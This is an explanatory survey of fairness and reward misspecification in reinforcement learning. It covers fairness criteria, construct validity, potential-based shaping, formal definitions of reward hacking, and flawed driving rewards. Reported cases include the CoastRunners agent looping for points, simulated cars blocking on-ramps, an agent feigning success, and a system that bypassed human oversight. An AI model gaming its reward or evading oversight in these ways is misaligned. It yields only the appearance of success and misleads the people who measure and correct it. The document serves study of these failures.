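# Fairness and alignment of reinforcement learning agents as specification problems

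## What it means to call fairness and alignment specification problems

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. Engineers have used it to play games, steer robots, place advertisements and time health messages. The people who build an agent also define its reward, and since they can rarely write down everything they care about, they usually reward a proxy, such as clicks for interest or test scores for learning. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, worry that agents will pursue the proxy instead of what people care about. Researchers on fairness worry about decisions that treat groups of people unequally, and others worry about reported progress that turns out not to be real. These concerns have developed in separate literatures, but they might all have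 the same cause. Calling fairness and alignment specification problems means attributing them to a gap between what people meant and what they wrote down or measured.

### The reinforcement learning loop

A tutoring app for school mathematics illustrates how a reinforcement learning agent works. At each step, the agent observes a state (the app's record of a pupil, such as recent answers and topics covered), picks an action (the next exercise) and receives a reward (say, one point for a correct answer). The pupil's record then changes, and the loop repeats. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in general form. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return.

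Designers often discount later rewards, so that the return becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The choice of γ can decide what the agent teaches. Suppose a hard exercise lowers the pupil's score by one point now but, because it clears up a misunderstanding, raises it by three points ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, that later gain is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, just enough to justify the exercise. With γ = 0.8, it is worth about 0.32, and the agent gets a higher return by setting something easy. A lower γ can still be reasonable because, as Gazi and colleagues point out, heavier discounting steadies learning when data are scarce, though it also tilts the agent towards short-term results.

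The simplest version of the problem, called a contextual bandit, has only one step. For each pupil, the app decides once whether to offer sessions with a human tutor, records the outcome, and moves on to the next pupil, whose situation does not depend on the last decision. The return is therefore the single reward. Many decisions that fairness researchers study, such as whether to hire an applicant or release a defendant, have roughly this structure, although they often use a model that predicts an outcome rather than an agent that learns by acting.

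### Ideal, design and revealed specification

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels at which a system's task can be described. The ideal specification is what the designers want, for example that a robot move a mug from one place to another in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is what they wrote down, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects, as a proxy for not breaking things, and penalises slowness or a wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the robot does once deployed.

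For the tutoring app, the ideal specification might be that pupils understand mathematics and can still use it next year. The design specification is one point per correct answer. If the agent learns to keep setting easy exercises, that behavior is the revealed specification. It is also reward hacking, which means gaining more reward in a way that does worse on what people wanted. Another example is a boat-racing agent that piles up points without finishing the race.

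Poorly written specifications explain only some of these gaps. Rudner and Toner give other reasons: some aims are hard to express as equations, aims that take many steps to reach are hard to learn from, and a system at large scale encounters situations its designers didn't foresee.

The literature uses the word "proxy" for several things. The true objective is the outcome that the designers or the affected people want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. A proxy reward is the reward the agent actually gets in place of that objective. A surrogate reward is a proxy that designers choose knowingly, because a stated target is too slow, noisy or hard to learn from. If the school wants better results in the June exam, an agent that waits for June gets only one reward per pupil per year, so a designer may sensibly use weekly quiz marks instead. Because the substitution is explicit,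 someone can check after the exam how well the quiz marks tracked the results. Gazi and colleagues review methods that build surrogate rewards from near-term outcomes with a causal link to the distant one.

A label is the recorded value that a predictive model learns to predict, and it can be misspecified even when there is no agent or reward. Amazon's experimental résumé screener, which Rudner and Toner discuss, rated applicants from one to five stars after training on the résumés of people the company had hired. The designers wanted strong candidates but the data recorded past hires, so the model learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice. A health programme makes the same kind of substitution when it uses the cost of care as its label for the need for care.

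### Three ways to be fair to two schools

Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal, or close, across groups. The difficulty is choosing the statistic. In the one-step decision about human tutors, suppose that a model gives each pupil a score of 0.8 or 0.2 for the risk of failing the June exam without help, and the app offers a tutor to everyone who scores 0.8. The figures below are invented, and they assume we know how tutored pupils would have done without the tutor, which no real school could observe.

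| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 500 | 500 |
| Would fail without help | 250 | 160 |
| Score 0.8 (tutor offered) | 250, of whom 200 would fail | 100, of whom 80 would fail |
| Score 0.2 (no offer) | 250, of whom 50 would fail | 400, of whom 80 would fail |
| Selection rate | 250/500 = 50% | 100/500 = 20% |
| True positive rate | 200/250 = 80% | 80/160 = 50% |
| Share who would fail, at score 0.8 | 200/250 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
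| Share who would fail, at score 0.2 | 50/250 = 20% | 80/400 = 20% |

Equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, would have the same share of each school receive an offer. The app fails that test by 30 percentage points. Equal true positive rates look only at the pupils who need help and ask whether the same share of them gets it; a struggling pupil at School B has a 50% chance of an offer against 80% at School A, so the app fails again. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) treats this condition as one half of a stricter one, equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. Calibration requires that a score correspond to the same frequency of failure in each group, and here the app passes exactly. (*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists a weaker relative of calibration, predictive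 value parity, alongside the other criteria.)

Repairing one failure at a time leaves the schools unequal on other measures. If the app offers tutors to 150 randomly chosen low scorers at School B, selection rates match at 50%, but only 30 of those pupils would have failed, so the true positive rate rises only to 69%, below School A's 80%. To match true positive rates, the app must reach 48 more failing pupils, which takes 240 extra offers. School B then has a selection rate of 68%, and only 38% of its tutored pupils needed the tutor, against 80% at School A. Under both repairs, pupils with the same score of 0.2 have different chances of getting a tutor depending on their school.

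The conflict does not come from a clumsy model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it is close to unavoidable. They pair calibration with two balance conditions, which generalise equal error rates: people who have the property in question should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who lack it. The core of the argument is short. Let p be the share of a group with the property, y their average score, and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration forces the group's overall average score to equal p, so

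p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and hence (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y).

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y) must also be the same, and the groups must have equal base rates. The only exception is perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0. In the two schools p is 50% and 32%, so no imperfect score could satisfy all the conditions. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms, and an approximate version holds when the conditions are only nearly met.

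The best-known example comes from American courts. Journalists led by Julia Angwin found that COMPAS, a tool for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that Black and white defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend, which can be true of the same scores that produced the disparity the journalists found.

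### Whether the number measures the thing

These calculations assume that the row "would fail" is accurate. In the COMPAS case, the corresponding row counted arrests. The tool's documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. Equal error rates in predicting arrests may therefore be unequal in predicting crimes.

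Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea from the social sciences into the study of algorithmic fairness. They divide it into seven aspects, including whether a measure covers all of what it is meant to measure, whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing, and what happens when people use it. They insist that validity is always a matter of degree. One of their examples is the models that many American school districts use to score teachers from changes in pupils' test results. A New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

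The swing from 6 to 96 suggests poor reliability, which comes from random error, whereas validity concerns systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models that grade other models' output. Averaging over more data reduces random error but not systematic error. A later analysis found that EVAAS, a model that scores teachers, consistently gave lower scores to those at schools with more non-white and poorer pupils. Jacobs and Wallach concede that better teachers may avoid those schools, but they think it far more likely that the scores reflect existing inequalities.

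A number can also be used as the reward that the agent maximises or as the measure by which somebody reports success, and its validity matters separately for each use. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, give an example of the second use, in which evaluators who want to save effort check a cleaning robot's work only for visible dirt. In the tutoring app, the share of correct answers could serve as both the reward and the headline result. Easy exercises would then raise both, and nothing in the report would show that pupils had learned little. Reporting the June exam results instead would expose the problem, provided the exam measures understanding. If the district then started rewarding the app on exam results, the exam would serve both purposes, and the school would need some other check.

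### Is unfairness a kind of misalignment?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, define an AI system as misaligned whenever it chooses behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, including the designer, the user and others whom the system affects. They therefore call problems of fairness and bias "fundamentally alignment problems". For example, an employer wants to select on ability and not on gender or race, but the algorithm's objective captures that goal badly. The resulting unfairness has the same cause as the clumsiness of a robot with a badly specified reward function.

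Whether an aligned system is also fair depends partly on whose intentions count as relevant. If only the designer's count, a lender that doesn't care about the applicants it rejects could have a system that is aligned but unfair. Rudner and Toner similarly note that a well-specified objective can still cause harm if the designer is malicious or does not care. Gabriel and Ghazavi address this problem by extending alignment from individuals to society. They observe that most technical work aligns one agent with one person, whereas biased systems in criminal justice or health care show "social value misalignment", a failure to match what a society wants from them.

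The main objection is that a society may not agree on what it wants. This is a problem for the ideal specification, the level that the other two are supposed to match. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct. People understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways, so a dispute between, say, calibration and equal error rates is a dispute about values, even though it is expressed mathematically. No one can tell from the table of the two schools which row the app ought to equalise. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) accordingly concentrates on defining the unfairness in question, a step that comes before anyone scores a model on a benchmark. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that as one adds people whose values matter, the set of preferences they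 all share shrinks towards nothing. All that remains is a few words such as "justice" and "welfare", which are too coarse to serve as an objective. A system may also be well aligned for its owner and misaligned for the people it scores.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede much of this. They note that welfare economics offers no coherent way to add up individual utilities without a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that any such judgement will leave some people's values unserved. The objection also has limits. A teacher's score that jumps from 6 to 96 is a poor measure however one defines good teaching.

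Their reply to missing agreement comes from the law and economics of contracts. Real contracts almost never cover every contingency. The parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, courts cannot verify some facts, and sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and expect a third party to fill it later. Rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, so misspecification is routine. Yet incomplete contracts mostly work. Suppose that a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because law and custom supply an implied term and she expects to lose money or reputation, or to feel shame, if she ignores it. A robot rewarded in the same way knocks the vase over. On this account, the robot lacks access to the outside norms and institutions that complete the worker's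 contract. Nobody has to agree in advance on a full list of values. A fixed rule about vases would not be enough either, since the boxes may hold urgent medical equipment, or the vase may be sacred.

It is less clear how far the reply applies to fairness. Breaking a vase is usually an easy case, but communities disagree about which row of the table to choose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that the penalties that discipline people are hard to transfer to machines, and they leave open whether robots will need specialised legal institutions. Prevailing norms can also be unjust. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the Moral Machine experiment, which collected millions of people's intuitions about dilemmas for self-driving cars and found that people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people of higher status. A machine that inferred its implied terms from such norms would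 learn the same tendency. Gabriel and Ghazavi would instead look for principles that the affected people could widely endorse after inclusive discussion, while LaCroix holds that institutions must keep managing the conflict and give affected communities ways to contest the objective. Either approach may produce a decision about which pupils get the tutors, but it remains an open question whether a gap that only a political decision can close is a gap in the specification.

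## A boat race agent that scores points without finishing

People can agree on the goal of a boat race without making a political decision. Most people understand the goal of the computer game CoastRunners as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company trained a reinforcement learning agent on this game.

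The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The score therefore served as both the proxy reward and the measure of progress. Anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have concluded that OpenAI had built a better-than-human racer.

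The post suggests letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, asking people to rate its runs, or training it on many similar games so that it picks up a common-sense idea of what a race is. Clark and Amodei warn that the last approach could also fail, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes are much higher.

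### Why circling pays, and how to stop paying for it

As a made-up example, suppose a run lasts 120 seconds, just enough time to complete the course. Finishing earns 100 points once, and each 20-second loop in the lagoon earns 30. Six loops earn 180 points, so an agent that maximises its return never finishes. Raising the reward for finishing to 200 would fix this, but on a course that takes twice as long, looping would earn 360 points and the problem would come back.

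DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward given on the way to a goal because the final outcome comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. Designers of driving rewards also add such terms. Shaping rewards caused problems before CoastRunners. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) describes an agent from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for progress towards a destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever.

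Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent progress along the course. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential works like height on a hill. The agent earns reward for climbing and loses it on the way down, so a walk that ends where it started earns nothing overall. In the lagoon, let the potential be 0 at the entrance and 10, 20 and 30 at the three targets, with γ = 1. The agent gains 10 points at each target and loses 30 when it returns to the entrance, so six loops now earn 0 instead of 180. If the potential is also 0 at the start of the course and after the run ends, the shaping terms on the route to the finish cancel too, so finishing earns 100 points and looping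 earns 0.

The argument for γ below 1 is nearly as short. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first term shrinks to nothing in a long run, and is zero in a short one if the final state has zero potential. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows something more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless too.)

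This guarantee applies to whatever reward the designer started with, good or bad. According to OpenAI, the target points were the game's own scoring rule, not a bonus added to a reward for finishing. Adding a potential would therefore leave the agent with the same incentive to stay in the lagoon. To change that incentive, the designer would first have to reward finishing and then turn the targets into a potential.

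In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a robot on a five-by-five grid that can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent trained on this count plus potential-based shaping ended with a count of 23 out of 24 but delivered no dirt. Shaping didn't help, as the theorem would lead one to expect. After Osei added a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, along with recorded examples of proper cleaning, the agent delivered two of the four pieces. The evidence is thin because it comes from one fixed layout and the figures don't fully agree. Both agents start and finish with the same sensor count, yet Osei reports different gains for them.

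### When a proxy can be hacked at all

The boat illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a stand-in measure tends to produce perverse results. It takes its name from a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could be immune to it. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions, one true and one proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

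J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other can improve the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition does not require that a learning algorithm would make the switch.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room, or [1, 1, 1]. A proxy that rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0], is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, [1, 1, 0], is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Ignoring differences in value is also risky. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards each with 1 is unhackable. If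 the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

Even the safe example fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. Under [1, 1, 0], the attic policy scores 0.5 and the kitchen policy 0, but their true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the ranking is reversed.

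The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where one can nudge the probability of each action a little in any direction. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank all the policies identically. The set of all policies contains an open set, so the only safe proxies there are a constant reward, which gives the agent nothing to learn from, and a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

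The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If one plots policies by these frequencies, those with equal return lie on parallel flat surfaces, like the contour lines of an evenly sloping field. The returns for two different rewards usually increase in different directions, so there is always some small change in policy that raises one and lowers the other. This remains true if one considers only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for such a change.

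When the set of policies is finite, by contrast, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, not constant, and not equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses the order of two policies. Just before two policies swap places, they tie, and the reward at that point no longer distinguishes between them but doesn't reverse any comparison. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set, so the robot that either cleans a room or doesn't can have such a proxy.

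Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or look for methods that don't maximise a reward. They also concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. For example, a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would wash no dishes but solve climate change, although no agent is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

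### Doing worse than the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) seek a definition that separates reasonable proxies from bad ones. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal under ordinary behaviour, so they start from a base policy that represents that behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

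One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence a larger number of human-like drivers. The true reward is low total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, commute times fall as average speed rises. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

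*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw and colleagues' definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues, and it usually is. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 50, and training on the proxy raises it to 90, after which it falls to 80 while the proxy return keeps rising. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, that fall makes the proxy and true reward a hackable pair. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, there is no hacking because 80 is still above 50. Laidlaw and colleagues also exclude a proxy that is the true reward with its sign reversed, since it was never a reasonable stand-in, whereas the earlier definition counts it as hackable.

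The cleaning robot is an example of the opposite case. Suppose the base policy cleans all three rooms, with one unrewarded step in the corridor, and the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.58 under that policy. Skipping the kitchen doesn't lower the proxy return, so a robot that skips it is also optimal on the proxy, but its true return is 2 instead of 3. This is reward hacking by the later definition. Among deterministic policies, it is not hacking by the earlier one, because the proxy return stays the same.

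The later definition, unlike the earlier one, depends on the choice of base policy, and a poor enough base policy can make almost any behaviour acceptable. If the base policy for CoastRunners is human play, the score presumably tracks progress, and an agent that never finishes does worse than the people it outscored. But if the base policy is an untrained agent that drifts around and never finishes either, circling the lagoon is no worse, so it doesn't count under the definition.

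In return, the base policy supplies a way to limit the damage. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

as long as the new policy goes nowhere that the base policy never goes. With r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.33. If the agent has to move much further from normal behaviour to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² = 4, the bound falls to −1 and no longer rules out hacking. They therefore train agents with a penalty on χ². The table gives median true returns over five training runs.

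| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

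Every agent ended up below the base policy without the penalty and above it with the penalty. The improvement is large for traffic and glucose but small for the pandemic, where the agent still misses most of the possible gain. These results also make the method look somewhat better than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at its best strength, which a designer who couldn't see the true reward would have no way to identify. In the language-model experiment, the "true" reward is itself a larger learned model, which they found an agent could also hack.

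Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the definition and change the training. Since many true rewards are consistent with a given proxy and a given r, they choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. They work out that worst case exactly, which gives the bound

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

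For the two examples above, the new bound is tighter, at 0.6 instead of 0.33 and −0.79 instead of −1. Both bounds reach zero when the proxy gain equals √((1 − r²)χ²), so they certify the same policies as free of hacking and differ in how much improvement they guarantee. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method across five environments, as expected from a method that optimises the worst case. They also report higher average returns over a wide range of correlations, which was less predictable. Someone still has to supply a value for r, and neither guarantee covers situations that the base policy never encounters.

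### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Laidlaw and colleagues took their traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators from an earlier paper by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested whether faulty proxy rewards do more harm when agents are more capable. It used nine faulty proxies across these simulators and the Atari game Riverraid, and divided the faults into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. In an error of scope, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

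They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at some threshold, which they call a phase transition. In the merging lane case, small models let the autonomous car join the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger models had the car block the ramp, which raised average speed because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those trying to join. A designer who had tested only the smaller models would have had little warning of this change.

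Model size is a rough measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The results were mostly similar, but one Riverraid proxy that caused no harm as models grew did lower the true reward when training went on longer. The count of five out of nine therefore depends partly on which kind of capability one increases.

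In most of these failures the proxy and the goal were strongly and positively correlated, even in the fully trained agent, so a poor correlation doesn't explain them. The exception was the merging lane with speed in place of commute time, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation between much the same two quantities under human-like driving. The correlation depends on whose behaviour one samples, which is why their definition includes a base policy.

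More capability did not always hurt. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger models flew better, lived longer and earned more of the game's own points, which served as the true reward. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level.)

The glucose case raises a different doubt, because which agent is misbehaving depends on what the patient wants. Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent for lowering a diabetic patient's health risk, but took the true objective to be the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. The larger models reduced the risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues count as misalignment. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator but treat health as the true objective, and the fault in their proxy is that it counts the cost of insulin. Each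 pair of rewards produces a case of hacking.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could flag a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their simple detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

All of this comes from simulators and from networks that are tiny by today's standards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers, including 16 told for the first time by the scientists involved. One agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success, and another system bypassed human oversight of a physical manipulation task. The collection leaves out most tests staged to provoke bad behaviour and concentrates on surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else. Dharna and colleagues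 argue that these failures persist in large models trained on internet data, which can make them worse. This claim is relevant to coding agents that learn from automated tests. The collection is good evidence that the pattern persists, but it cannot show how often it occurs, since nobody submits an account of an agent that behaved as expected.

The same collection also describes a welcome surprise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move so unconventional that some players thought its operator had made a mistake. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that players learn to make this type of move, a shoulder hit, only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth and won the game. The move was as unexpected as the boat circling a lagoon, but AlphaGo's designers could reward winning itself, so a strange move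 that won was what they wanted.

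## Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

No rule defines a good drive the way the rules of Go define winning. A designer has to weigh arrival, speed, comfort, the law and the safety of everyone nearby, and combine them into one number, the reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions that researchers had chosen. Most of those they could score gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway through its trip than to one that stays parked.

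### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included all 13 they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and six from respected venues that focus on driving. They picked ten "arbitrarily" for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details. They then developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

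| Check | What goes wrong | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for results | 13 of 19 shaped the reward; none of the 8 studied closely offered a safety guarantee |
| Preference order | The returns rank two drives in the opposite order to people | 7 of 9 failed |
| Indifference point | The returns favour driving at a risk that people would reject | All 9 failed |
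| Learnable loophole | Trained agents repeat bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something people care about | No count; passenger comfort is one example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count; a crash penalty and a repair bill could overlap |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
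| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. Unless such terms take the potential-based form, they can change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Jaritz and colleagues (2018), who trained an agent on a racing game, admitted their car missed the best line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gave a simple theoretical example in which even slightly confusing means with ends makes the agent do badly on the true reward.

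Shaping also made results harder to interpret. Only three of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping reported the return. Most compared policies on other measures, so a reader who saw frequent collisions couldn't tell whether the agent had learned badly or learned what the reward encouraged.

### A crash halfway against a parked car

For the preference test, Knox and colleagues chose two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. One of the ten papers described a task in which collisions seemed impossible, which left nine reward functions to score.

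One of the seven failures comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017). Its reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car lies wholly in the opposite lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre trip therefore earns

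500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501,

while a parked car earns 0. One metre of progress outweighs the damage from 49,999 such crashes.

A reward can also fail because it punishes standing still. Wang and colleagues (2020) subtracted 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, and they penalised the car at every step for falling short of its desired speed. Knox and colleagues estimate that a parked car ends with about −3,711 points and a crashed car with 175.

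These figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and on the car driving flawlessly until the crash. They also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would not change the ranking for the CARLA reward, because the progress comes before the penalty. In one highway task, where stopping would be dangerous, Knox and colleagues used a car that is never deployed as the baseline, rather than a parked car, and gave it a return of zero.

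A reward can fail the test without leading an agent to try to crash. Under the CARLA reward, a completed trip earns 1,003 points, twice as much as a crash, so an agent that can drive safely scores more by completing the trip. The problem arises when an agent can't drive safely, because it still scores more by setting off and crashing than by staying parked.

### How much risk a reward accepts

People make a similar choice when they decide not to drive in severe weather. Suppose a car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

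G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds half a trip length. Hence

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

For a 10 km trip with returns of 0 for staying parked, 100 for success and −100 for a crash, p = 100/200 = 0.5. The car therefore breaks even at one completed trip per crash, or 1.5 × 10 = 15 km between crashes. Any car that averages more than 15 km gets a higher return by driving than by staying parked. If the crash return is −10,000 instead, p = 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. The car then needs 100 completed trips per crash to break even, which is 1,005 km between crashes.

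The two rewards that passed the preference test do poorly on this one. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections, with a reward of 1 for success, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. With these returns, crossing and waiting are equally good when the probability of success is 0.835, or about one crash in six attempts. On a turn of 20 metres, that is one crash every 0.11 km.

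The other, from Cai and colleagues (2019), breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. The study lists its crash return as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, which fits the 1.02 km figure. The penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and the estimate uses a speed of about 1.35 metres per second, roughly walking pace. At 10 metres per second, with all else equal, the same reward would break even at about 45 km per crash.

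Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with crash rates for American drivers. The law lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk, so they treat the rates for sober and drunk teenagers as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. Their estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old is about 2,000 km per crash, and none of the nine rewards required driving that safe. Even the strictest would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often, or about once per kilometre. In the 10 km example, a crash return of −10,000 would require only about half the drunk teenager's distance per crash.

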